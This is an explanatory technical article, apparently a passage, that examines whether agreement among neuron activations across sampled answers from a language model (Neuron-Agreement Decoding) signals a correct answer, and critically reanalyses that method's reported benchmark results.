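# Whether Neuron Agreement Inside a Language Model Signals a Correct Answer

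## What does it mean for a model's neurons to agree about an answer?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When asked the same question several times, it often gives different answers, some right and some wrong, and their wording gives little indication of which are right. Researchers therefore look for signs of correctness in the numbers the model computes while producing each token. One possible sign is agreement between neurons, which are small units of that computation.

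The idea dates from October 2025, when Chen, Wang and colleagues reported in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* that when a model answers the same question many times, its correct answers activate fewer neurons than its wrong ones, and more similar sets of them. They concluded that internal activity alone is enough to pick out good answers, and built Neuron-Agreement Decoding (NAD) to select answers this way. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

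### From a token to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Suppose a model has to continue the text "7 × 8 =". It looks up a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, for the last token, the equals sign. This vector is the token's initial hidden state. Each layer adds something to the hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer. GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers and uses a vector of 768 numbers.

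A layer makes two additions, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. Attention comes first. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from their hidden states, which is how the vector at the equals sign can come to carry something about the 7 and the 8. The feed-forward block then works on the equals sign alone. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Each neuron multiplies the hidden state by its own input weights, which gives a single number, and passes that number through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. If neuron *i* has activation *n*ᵢ and a fixed output vector **w**ᵢ, the block as a whole adds

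*n*₁**w**₁ + *n*₂**w**₂ + *n*₃**w**₃ + …

to the hidden state, so a neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Ideally, "56" gets most of the probability. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

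Researchers can take measurements at several points along this path. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, lists them in order: what individual components add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the meaning of the finished text. Each can be computed from the one before it, but each step loses information. For instance, many different sets of additions sum to the same hidden state, so a record of neuron activity contains detail that the hidden state lacks. This does not show that the extra detail is related to whether the answer is correct.

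### Many answers to one question

A language model can give different answers to the same question when it picks its tokens by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after a "temperature" setting has sharpened or flattened them. Each token depends on the text before it, so one unusual token early on can lead two runs to different methods and different results. Chen and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.6.

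Researchers judge whether an answer is correct using a check outside the model. For competition mathematics or multiple-choice science, they compare the final answer with a key, and for programming they run the code on tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks in use already provide such a yes-or-no verdict, but that correctness is hard to define for open-ended writing. Comparison with a key tests only the final answer, so a derivation with two errors that cancel counts as right.

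The simplest way to choose among a batch of sampled answers is a majority vote, also known as self-consistency, which keeps the most common final answer. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is right 60% of the time on a question with only one possible wrong answer, and calculate that the vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If the model's most common answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. A majority vote also requires final answers that can be matched with each other, and two correct programs are rarely identical.

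Best-of-N selection avoids the matching. It samples N answers, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Which answer it keeps therefore depends on how the score is defined, and neuron agreement is one proposed score.

### Three measures that share a name

Papers use "agreement" and "consensus" for at least three different quantities.

**Cross-sample agreement** compares several answers to the same question. For each answer, Chen and colleagues record an activated neuron set, which consists of the neurons whose contribution to the generated tokens passes a threshold, pooled over the whole response. Two answers agree to the extent that their sets overlap. The claim that correct answers resemble each other inside the model refers to this overlap.

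**Cross-layer agreement** can be measured from a single answer and does not use neuron sets. The unembedding can be applied to the hidden state at any layer, which shows which token the model would have favoured had it stopped at, say, layer 10. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines "internal consistency" as the share of intermediate layers whose prediction matches the final one. If a 32-layer model ends on "True", and 24 of its 31 intermediate layers also predict "True", its internal consistency is 24/31, or about 0.77.

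"Neuron consensus" can also refer to **the number of distinct neurons** that one answer activates. *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, University of Pittsburgh, 2026) uses the term this way, with fewer neurons meaning higher consensus, and credits the idea to the 2025 work from Fudan University. The Fudan group did report that correct answers activate fewer neurons, but they used "consensus" for the overlap between answers. They presented the neuron count separately and gave it its own selection rule.

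The number of neurons two answers activate doesn't determine how many they share. One answer might activate only neurons 1, 2 and 3, and another only neurons 4, 5 and 6, so they have none in common. Two other answers might each activate the same 10,000 neurons. Evidence that correct answers activate few neurons therefore doesn't by itself show that they activate the same ones.

Neuron agreement is a similarity that researchers calculate between answers, not a vote among neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the hidden state at one token of one answer, and the other 63 answers have no influence on it. To measure agreement, a researcher records this activity, sets a threshold, pools over tokens and chooses a similarity formula. Different choices would change how much the same answers agree.

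The election metaphor is weak even within a single layer. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) describes seven "consensus neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using "consensus" in yet another sense, to mean that the neurons tend to fire together on a single token. Balogh calls another neuron a "vote counter" because its activation summarises what the rest of the layer is doing. Setting the vote counter to zero changes the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.1%.

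### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two ways. It ranks well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It is well calibrated if its values are accurate probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups answers with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's mean score and the fraction of its answers that are correct.

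Here are six invented answers to one question, with two invented scores.

| Answer | Verdict | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| B | right | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| C | right | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| D | wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| E | wrong | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| F | wrong | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Score P ranks the answers perfectly. In all nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer scores higher, so P's AUROC is 1. As probabilities, though, its values are much too high on average. They average 0.96 when only half the answers are right, which gives a calibration error of about 0.46 if all six answers go into one group. Score Q gives every answer 0.50, and half the answers are right, so its calibration error is zero. But Q is useless for choosing an answer because every pair is tied, and since ties count as half a win, its AUROC is 0.5. Subtracting 0.46 from every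 value of P would remove its overconfidence on average without changing the ranking.

Best-of-N accuracy, the share of questions on which the selected answer is right, also measures ranking, but it depends only on the top-ranked answer. If B and D swap P scores, the right answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78, and best-of-N still selects A. If instead B keeps its original score and D's rises to 0.995, the AUROC is 0.67 and best-of-N selects a wrong answer.

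An AUROC of 0.78 would be ordinary. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a usual range of 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In the paper's simulation, at an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough low-scoring answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also meant withholding 52% of the valid ones.

The natural test of neuron agreement is how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. An overlap of 0.8 between two neuron sets isn't meant to imply that either answer has an 80% chance of being right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly relies on AUROC, a ranking measure, because a model's self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement between sampled answers comes in coarse steps. Relying on ranking is common in the field. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed,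 146 judge their scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking measures. These measures are enough for picking the best of 64 answers, but not for deciding whether to act on the chosen answer.

Unlike a probe, neuron overlap requires no training. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, which researchers fit to answers already marked right or wrong, leaving the model itself unchanged. Sarfati and colleagues note that a probe may rank well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. A successful probe shows that researchers can extract information about correctness from the hidden states, but Xie and colleagues caution that it does not show how the model uses that information when it generates text. A probe, or any other score, can also do well across a mixed set of questions just by responding to how hard each question is.

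### The within-question test

Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with a thought experiment. In it, a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard questions right 5% of the time. A confidence score assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. This score is perfectly calibrated, and if there are as many easy questions as hard ones, its overall AUROC is 0.95. But it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score.

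A within-question test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so a score can't do well just by tracking how difficult each question is. Taubenfeld and colleagues form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question, pool the pairs from all questions, and count how often the right answer has the higher score. They drew 30 answers per question. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers supplies 225 pairs, one with 29 right answers supplies 29, and one that the model always gets right supplies none, so questions of medium difficulty have the most influence on the result.

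Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways of obtaining a confidence score, across nine models and four sets of questions. The best-calibrated method was not the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones to the same question. That method, in which the model rates its own answer as 0 or 1, ranked the right answer higher in only 52.2% of pairs. The best method on this within-question test used the probability the model assigned to "1" instead of the rating itself, and ranked the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs.

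Cross-sample agreement has an advantage here because it only compares answers to the same question. Pooling agreement scores from different questions into a single AUROC removes that advantage, because the answers to an easy question may all resemble one another more than the answers to a hard one do.

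## How is neuron agreement measured?

Neuron-Agreement Decoding represents each sampled answer as a set of neurons, measures how much the sets overlap, and keeps one answer. Chen and colleagues published the formulas and settings in October 2025. Their abstract for the 2026 conference describes the same method, with no mention of a change in definition.

### A neuron's contribution to a token

Take again the model that continues "7 × 8 =" with "56". The direct path from a neuron to the raw score for "56" consists of multiplication and addition, apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding, so a researcher can work out how much of that score came directly from any one neuron. This amount is the neuron's contribution to the token. For neuron *i*, Chen and colleagues compute it as

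SiLU(*g*ᵢ) × (**u** · **w**ᵢ)

The gate value *g*ᵢ is the hidden state multiplied by one set of the neuron's input weights. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so SiLU(*g*ᵢ) measures how strongly the neuron responds to the text so far. The vector **w**ᵢ is the neuron's fixed output vector, and **u** is the row of the unembedding matrix for the token the model generated next. Their dot product is how much one unit of the neuron's output raises that token's raw score.

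Suppose one neuron has a SiLU(*g*) of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 with the row for "56". It contributes 0.6. Another neuron might respond more strongly, with a SiLU(*g*) of 5, but have a dot product of only 0.01, so it contributes 0.05. If the model had generated "54" instead, the gate values at the equals sign would have been the same, but the dot products would have been different, and so would the ranking of the neurons.

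### From one token to a whole answer

For each generated token, Chen and colleagues take the 64 highest contributions in every layer, pool them, and keep the 500 highest. In a model with 36 layers of 10,000 neurons each, the per-layer cut leaves 2,304 of 360,000 neurons, and the final cut leaves 500, or about 0.14%. The per-layer cut saves computation. It also means that no layer can supply more than 64 of the 500, so the neurons always come from at least eight layers.

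A neuron counts as activated for a token if its contribution ranks in the top 500, however strong or weak that contribution is. Answers differ in which neurons reach the top 500 and in how much that group changes from token to token. Over 32 tokens, the pooled set can range from 500 neurons, if the same ones rank in the top 500 every time, to 16,000, if no neuron does so more than once.

Chen and colleagues pool the tokens by cutting the answer into chunks of 32 tokens, collecting the activated neurons of each chunk, and taking the union of these sets. They write that the chunks help to capture localised information. But when the threshold applies to each token separately, chunking doesn't change the final set, provided each token keeps its full context, because a neuron belongs to the union if it reached the top 500 for at least one token. The chunks do provide convenient places to stop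 early.

The union ignores the order in which neurons appeared and how often each one qualified, so a neuron that qualified once in a long answer counts as much as one that qualified at every token. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping only the neurons with the highest contributions across the whole response, with limits from 2,000 to 200,000 neurons. The neuron counts of correct and incorrect answers differed most with no limit, and the main method has none. This comparison used an answer key, although NAD doesn't need one when it runs.

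### The Model Utilization Index

The activated neuron set comes from an earlier paper, *Model Utility Law* (Cao, Ying and colleagues, 2025), which compares models by how much of their capacity they use on a task as well as by their test scores. Its Model Utilization Index (MUI) is the number of distinct neurons a model activates over a whole set of questions, divided by the total number of neurons in the model. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 25.8% of the questions correctly with an MUI of 4.3%, while the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 84.5% correctly with an MUI of 2.3%.

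Across models and six sets of questions combined, Cao and colleagues fitted the relationship

MUI = 26.049 − 3.534 ln(*P*)

where *P* is accuracy and both quantities are percentages. On this curve, doubling a model's accuracy goes with an MUI about 2.4 percentage points lower, and a model with perfect accuracy would still activate about 9.8% of its neurons. Cao and colleagues interpret a low MUI as a sign of a capable model that needs little effort.

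NAD applies the same idea to individual answers from one model, but with a different threshold. Cao and colleagues keep the top 0.1% of neurons in each layer, which would be 10 neurons per layer in the 36-layer example. NAD keeps the top 500 neurons across all layers, with at most 64 from any one layer.

Cao and colleagues also use MUI to measure how varied a set of questions is. About 600 questions spread over mathematics, programming and general knowledge gave roughly the same MUI as 1,200 questions from a single area. This makes sense because MUI is based on the union of the neurons used across all the questions, so a question raises it only by using neurons that the other questions did not. "Effort" is therefore a loose name for what MUI measures, since a model that used the same neurons very intensively for every question would have a low MUI.

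### What the contribution score leaves out

The NAD formula omits part of the neuron's activation. In older transformers, each neuron has one set of input weights, and the formula of Cao and colleagues fits that design. Chen and colleagues tested NAD on models that use a newer design, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets. One set gives the gate value *g*ᵢ, the other gives an "up" value, and the activation is SiLU(*g*ᵢ) multiplied by the up value. The NAD formula contains only the gate value. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both the layer's output and the score, and the up value appears only in the formula for the output.

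This matters because the up value can be negative. In the example above, a neuron with a score of 0.6 and an up value of −1 lowers the raw score of "56" by 0.6, yet NAD would rank it as a strong contributor. With an up value of 0.01, it would hardly affect the token. *NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Fudan group, describes a method that uses the full product of gate and up values and does not project onto the vocabulary. The method also keeps some of the timing information that NAD discards, by counting how many previously unused neurons appear in each block of 32 tokens. Whether NAD would choose different answers with the full product is an open question, but it would be fairly easy to test.

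Even with the up value restored, the score would miss neurons that suppress tokens. A neuron that lowers the raw score of "56" has a negative contribution to it and is very unlikely to reach the top 500. More importantly, the softmax depends on the differences between raw scores. A neuron that lowers the raw score of "54" by 3 and leaves that of "56" unchanged makes "56" more probable, but its contribution is zero. Conversely, a neuron that raises every token's raw score equally can have a high contribution without changing any probability. If a model avoids a mistake because some of its neurons suppress the wrong token, the activated set may include none of those neurons.

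NAD also misses indirect effects. A neuron in an early layer changes the hidden state that all later layers work on, so it can influence the output without directly raising the final token's score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and traces influence from neuron to neuron to find those responsible for each step. A neuron that helps the model get from Dallas to Texas may be essential to the answer "Austin" but add almost nothing directly to that token's score, so NAD would leave it out at that token.

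Attention affects NAD only by changing the hidden states that the neurons receive. If the model uses information from different parts of the question for two answers, NAD can detect this only if different neurons activate as a result.

The score does pick out neurons that matter for the task. When Cao and colleagues switched off the neurons it selected in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number at random. This doesn't show that the selected neurons distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cao and colleagues also replaced the score with alternatives, including the raw activation and a gradient-based measure. The relationship between MUI and accuracy largely held, with an average correlation of 0.78, but more models fell far from the curve.

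Other methods for ranking neurons also produce somewhat different rankings. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) combines two of them, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, to find the least important neurons. Of the 30% of neurons that the combined ranking selected to switch off, 65.9% were in the bottom 30% under both methods. Which neurons count as activated therefore depends partly on the scoring method, and a different score could make the same two answers look more or less alike.

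### Comparing the sets

Chen and colleagues compare two answers' neuron sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Sixty-four answers make 2,016 pairs, and the results fill a 64-by-64 table, with 1s on the diagonal because those entries compare each answer with itself.

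Four small sets are enough to show how the selection works:

- A = {1, 2, 3, 4}
- B = {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}
- C = {1, 2, 6, 7}
- D = {1, 8, 9}

A and B share neurons 1, 2 and 3 and contain six different neurons between them, so their Jaccard index is 3/6, or 0.50. A and C share two neurons out of six, which gives 0.33, and B and C share three out of six, which gives 0.50. D shares only neuron 1 with the others, so its index is 1/6 with A and with C, and 1/7 with B.

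| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.17 | 2.00 |
| D | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 | 1.48 |

Chen and colleagues propose four rules for choosing an answer. **Global Medoid** picks the answer with the highest sum of similarities, which here is B. Every other answer, including outliers, influences the result.

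**kNN-Agreement** adds up only an answer's *k* highest similarities to other answers. With *k* = 2, B gets 1.00, A and C get 0.83 each, and D gets 0.33, so B wins again. With *k* = 1, A, B and C tie at 0.50. A small *k* lets a few very similar answers beat the majority. For example, if two of the 64 answers were nearly identical, they would rank first under *k* = 1 even if the other 62 all shared a different method. The paper doesn't state *k*, so the results for this rule can't be reproduced from its text alone.

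**DBSCAN**, a standard clustering algorithm, groups answers that have enough neighbours within a chosen distance and leaves out isolated ones. Distance here is 1 minus the Jaccard index. The rule then picks the medoid of the largest cluster. If the maximum distance is 0.5 and one neighbour is enough, A, B and C form a cluster, D is left out, and the rule picks B. If the maximum distance is 0.4, no answer has a neighbour, so no cluster forms. The paper does not state the maximum distance or the number of neighbours required. Its printed formula also adds up all the similarities within the cluster without reference to the candidate, so every candidate would get the same total. This looks like a mistake, since the accompanying text describes a medoid.

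**MinAct** ignores overlap and picks the answer with the fewest activated neurons. Here that is D, with three, which the agreement rules rank last. The example doesn't determine whether B or D is correct. Chen and colleagues present all four rules as variants of NAD and don't settle which works best for which pattern of answers.

### How set size affects agreement

The Jaccard index depends on the sizes of the sets as well as their contents. If one answer activates 1,000 neurons and another activates the same 1,000 plus 1,000 more, their index is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. No two sets of these sizes can score higher, because the index cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger.

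The Jaccard index can make a long answer look like an outlier. Suppose that ten short answers activate 1,000 neurons each, and that any two of them share the same 600 neurons and no others. Any two then have an index of 600/1,400, or 0.43. An eleventh, longer answer activates every neuron that any of the ten did, plus 400 others, for a total of 5,000. Its index with each short answer is only 0.20, so the medoid rule ranks it last.

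Large sets can also overlap by chance. In a model with 360,000 neurons, two random sets have an expected index of about 0.05 if each covers a tenth of the neurons, and about 0.33 if each covers half. Long answers could therefore score as similar without any similarity in their reasoning. NAD does not correct for either effect. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller set would remove the penalty in the 1,000-in-2,000 case, but would make very large sets look similar to almost everything.

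How much length matters depends on how quickly the sets stop growing. Cao and colleagues found no significant difference in MUI between short and long texts, but they pooled 600 to 1,200 samples at a time and limited the tested model's responses to 1,024 tokens each. Answers in the NAD experiments can be much longer. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B generated 55.2 million tokens for 64 answers to each of 60 competition problems, or about 14,000 tokens per answer.

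The early-stopping version of NAD avoids differences in length by comparing only the first 32 tokens of each of the 64 answers. A selection rule picks one answer, and the model finishes only that one. Any remaining difference in set size comes from how much the top 500 changes over those 32 tokens. Because the model writes one full answer instead of 64, the total for the same model and problems fell from 55.2 million tokens to between 1.2 and 1.3 million.

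### Access and storage

NAD needs the model's weights and its internal values at every generated token, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it, but a customer who receives only text and token probabilities from a company's server cannot.

The method also has to suit the model's architecture. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which have many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. Ying and colleagues extended the contribution score to such models by multiplying it by the weight the model gives to each selected block. They used this extended score to compute MUI for 13 models with 20 to 200 billion parameters, and NAD could use the same definition.

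Chen and colleagues describe the extra computation as small and the storage as substantial. The amount of storage depends on what a researcher keeps. For a 14,000-token answer from a model with 360,000 neurons, storing every contribution as a two-byte number would take about 10 gigabytes, or more than 600 gigabytes for 64 answers to one question. Storing only the final set requires a yes or no for each neuron, which takes 45 kilobytes per answer and under 3 megabytes for all 64. Keeping a separate yes-or-no record for each 32-token chunk takes about 20 megabytes per answer and lets a researcher try different stopping points later.

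*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares neurons by the inputs that activate them, using MinHash to approximate the Jaccard index. MinHash compresses each set into a short list of numbers, and the fraction of positions at which two lists match estimates the Jaccard index of the original sets. The same technique would work for answers, but with only 2,016 pairs per question, the exact calculation already takes little compute.

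## Does neuron agreement pick out the correct answer?

On competition mathematics, choosing one of 64 answers by neuron agreement is more accurate than choosing at random, but on one of the three models tested it is much less accurate than a majority vote. On programming problems, it makes almost no difference. The evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments, in which Chen and colleagues tested NAD on three fairly small models.

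### The experiments

Two of the models come from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and have 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Think writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct answers more directly. The third, R1-Qwen3-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained to reason like its larger R1 model.

The mathematics problems come from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems from each year. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. HumanEval and MBPP require writing short Python programs, and LiveCodeBench v5 contains programming-contest problems.

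Chen and colleagues compare NAD with two baselines. The first is average accuracy, the share of all 64 answers that are right, which is also the expected score of a random choice. The second is a majority vote, which they use only for AIME and GPQA, with ties counted as failures. For code, they run only the selected program, and only once, to imitate a setting where running programs takes a lot of resources.

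The table gives the results in per cent for kNN-Agreement, which picks the answer with the highest total similarity to its *k* nearest neighbours. The "32 tokens" rows are for the early-stopping version.

| Model | Method | AIME | GPQA | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think | Average | 74.6 | 66.3 | 96.0 | 61.9 | 84.6 |
| | Majority vote | 86.7 | 68.2 | – | – | – |
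| | kNN | 85.0 | 68.7 | 98.2 | 61.7 | 86.0 |
| | kNN, 32 tokens | 80.0 | 67.2 | 97.6 | 63.5 | 85.2 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | Average | 70.6 | 58.1 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 83.7 |
| | Majority vote | 78.3 | 62.6 | – | – | – |
| | kNN | 78.3 | 62.6 | 89.6 | 57.5 | 84.4 |
| | kNN, 32 tokens | 78.4 | 56.1 | 94.5 | 56.9 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average | 51.7 | 59.2 | 90.8 | 34.1 | 75.4 |
| | Majority vote | 66.7 | 61.1 | – | – | – |
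| | kNN | 55.0 | 61.1 | 91.5 | 37.1 | 74.2 |
| | kNN, 32 tokens | 55.0 | 58.6 | 90.2 | 35.9 | 73.9 |

The comparison with average accuracy holds question difficulty fixed, as a within-question test does. Any real gain over the average must therefore come from distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

### Mathematics and science

On AIME, all four NAD rules beat average accuracy on all three models. On GPQA, they beat it in 10 of the 12 combinations of rule and model, and fell short by 0.1 percentage points in the other two.

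The paper's abstract also states that NAD "matches majority voting" on mathematics and science. Across all four rules, NAD beat the vote in one of 24 comparisons, tied in five and lost in 18. The claim is more accurate for kNN alone. With Qwen3-4B-Think, kNN solved 51 of the 60 AIME problems and the vote solved 52. With R1-Qwen3-8B, both solved 47. On GPQA, kNN tied with the vote on two models and beat it on the third by 0.5 points, which is one question if the set is the usual 198-question version.

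The exception is Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME, where kNN solved 33 problems and the vote solved 40. Voting raised accuracy 15 points above the average, while kNN raised it only 3.3 points. The final answers therefore contained much usable information that kNN missed.

The next table shows how much each of the four rules gains over average accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three models. The baseline is always the average accuracy in the main table. "Code" covers all three programming sets.

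| Rule | AIME | GPQA | Code | AIME, 32 tokens | GPQA, 32 tokens | Code, 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-Agreement | +7.1 | +2.9 | +0.3 | +5.5 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Global Medoid | +4.9 | +1.6 | 0.0 | +4.9 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| DBSCAN | +6.6 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +4.9 | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| MinAct | +8.3 | +1.6 | −1.8 | +7.2 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

MinAct has the largest mean gain on AIME, and it uses only the number of activated neurons, not agreement. Its lead over kNN is less than one problem per model, so the two perform about equally. The AIME results, the strongest in the paper, therefore don't show that the selection works because of agreement.

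### Code

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that NAD "consistently outperforms" average accuracy on programming problems, and they kept that wording for the 2026 conference. Their results don't support this claim. NAD beat the average in 18 of 36 comparisons (four rules, three models and three sets of problems). MinAct beat it in two of nine, and the three agreement rules beat it in 16 of 27. The mean gains of the agreement rules were between zero and 0.3 points.

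Some of the failures are more than marginal. Every rule scored below average with R1-Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, where kNN was lowest at 89.6% against an average of 92.1%. The same was true of every rule with Qwen3-4B-Think on LiveCodeBench. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same LiveCodeBench problems, the agreement rules gained 2.4 to 3.0 points.

This result is disappointing because a selector of this kind would be most useful for code, where a majority vote is hard to apply. Chen and colleagues suggest that neuron activity is less closely linked to correctness in code because the same function can be written in many valid ways. This seems plausible, since two correct programs that take different approaches might well activate different neurons. Agreement would then favour the more common approach, whether or not it was correct.

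The paper's main table and appendix also give different code baselines for the same models and problems. Each baseline is the average accuracy over 64 full answers, which shouldn't depend on whether a selector stops early. On LiveCodeBench, the three models average 61.9%, 58.5% and 34.1% in the main table, but 58.7%, 61.1% and 31.1% in the appendix.

A likely explanation is that the appendix averages come from one answer per problem. A method that keeps one answer per problem must solve a whole number of problems, and every NAD score matches a whole number out of 164 on HumanEval and out of 167 on LiveCodeBench. All six appendix averages for these two sets also match whole numbers, including 98, 102 and 52 problems on LiveCodeBench. Four of the six averages in the main table don't, as expected for a true average over 64 answers. If this is right, the main table has the more reliable baseline.

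The choice of average affects how good early stopping looks. With Qwen3-4B-Think on LiveCodeBench, kNN after 32 tokens scores 4.8 points above the appendix average but only 1.6 above the main-table average. But the appendix averages don't always make NAD look better. Across all 36 comparisons, early stopping beats the appendix averages 20 times and the main-table averages 24 times.

### How much could be luck?

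NAD keeps one answer per problem, so its score on 60 problems depends on 60 right-or-wrong outcomes. To see how much such a score can vary by chance, suppose that a selector has no information and draws one of the 64 answers at random for each problem, independently of the others. If a share *p* of the answers to a problem are right, that problem adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number solved. For a given average accuracy, the total is largest when all problems are equally hard. With Qwen3-4B-Think, whose average is 74.6%, the standard deviation of the score is then

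√(0.746 × 0.254 / 60) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points, a little over three problems. This is an upper limit. Real problems differ in difficulty, and a problem that the model always or never solves adds no variance. If the model always solved 35 of the problems, never solved 5, and solved the other 20 half the time, its average would be about the same and the standard deviation would be 3.7 points.

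The one-problem difference between kNN and the vote on this model is therefore far too small to show that either is better. kNN's 10.4-point gain over the average is more convincing, at 1.9 standard deviations using the upper limit and 2.8 using the example. On the other two models, the gains of 7.7 and 3.3 points are only 1.3 and 0.5 standard deviations using the upper limit.

Averaging the three models reduces the noise. On AIME, kNN's mean gain is 7.1 points, with a standard deviation of at most 3.5, and a selector with no information would gain that much roughly one time in 50. The evidence on GPQA is weaker, with a mean gain of 2.9 points and a standard deviation of at most 2.0. On code, the mean gain of 0.3 points is well within the noise, which is at most about 0.9 points.

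I would not read too much into the figure of one in 50, because Chen and colleagues had some freedom in what they tested. They tried four rules and do not say how they chose *k*. They also made their first observations about neuron agreement on Qwen3-4B-Think's answers to AIME 2024, which makes up half of the AIME test. kNN's largest gain is on that same model. A separate result for AIME 2025 would be a cleaner test.

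The seven-problem deficit against the vote on Qwen3-4B-Instruct is harder to judge, because both methods chose from answers to the same problems. If they disagreed about only seven problems and the vote was right each time, a split that one-sided in either direction would occur by chance one time in 64. If they disagreed about 13 and the vote won ten of them, the chance would be about 9%. Judging whether the deficit is due to chance would require the results for individual problems.

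Much of this noise is avoidable. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of how reasoning models backtrack, uses the same 60 problems but averages over 100 answers to each. This limits the standard deviation from sampling to about 0.6 points. A selector makes only one choice per batch of 64 answers, but repeating the selection on 16 new batches and averaging the scores would cut the upper limit on its standard deviation from 5.6 points to 1.4.

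### Choosing after 32 tokens

Thirty-two tokens is a sentence or two, which often does little more than restate the problem, so it would be surprising if neuron activity at that point predicted much about whether the final answer will be right.

On AIME, there is some sign that neuron agreement picks out the correct answer. All four rules beat the average on all three models, with mean gains of 4.9 to 7.2 points. Averaged over the models, stopping early did not lower Global Medoid's accuracy, and it lowered that of the other three rules by 1.1 to 1.7 points, or at most one problem in 60. The largest drops on a single model were about 5 points. For example, kNN fell from 85.0% to 80.0% on Qwen3-4B-Think.

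On GPQA the method mostly fails, with four of the 12 results above the average, one equal to it and seven below. R1-Qwen3-8B averages 58.1%, and after 32 tokens kNN scored 56.1%, DBSCAN 54.5% and Global Medoid 54.0%. MinAct matched the average. With full answers kNN had scored 62.6%, so stopping early lowered its score by 6.5 points. Early stopping consistently surpasses random sampling only on AIME, although Chen and colleagues write that it does so on their scientific benchmarks.

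If early agreement does help on AIME, it must be because some openings lead to right answers more often than others. Two answers that begin with the same 32 tokens have identical neuron sets at that point, since the model does the same computation for both, so the choice can't depend on what comes later. A more direct test would generate many continuations from the chosen opening and from randomly chosen ones, and compare how often they end in a right answer. This would also be far less noisy than a single continuation per problem.

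Chen and colleagues also tried later stopping points, up to 16,384 tokens. On AIME, kNN scored 86.7% when it stopped at 4,096 tokens and 85.0% with full answers, a difference of one problem. They suggest that later tokens add noise and dilute the early signal, but a difference this small doesn't need an explanation.

### What the token saving means

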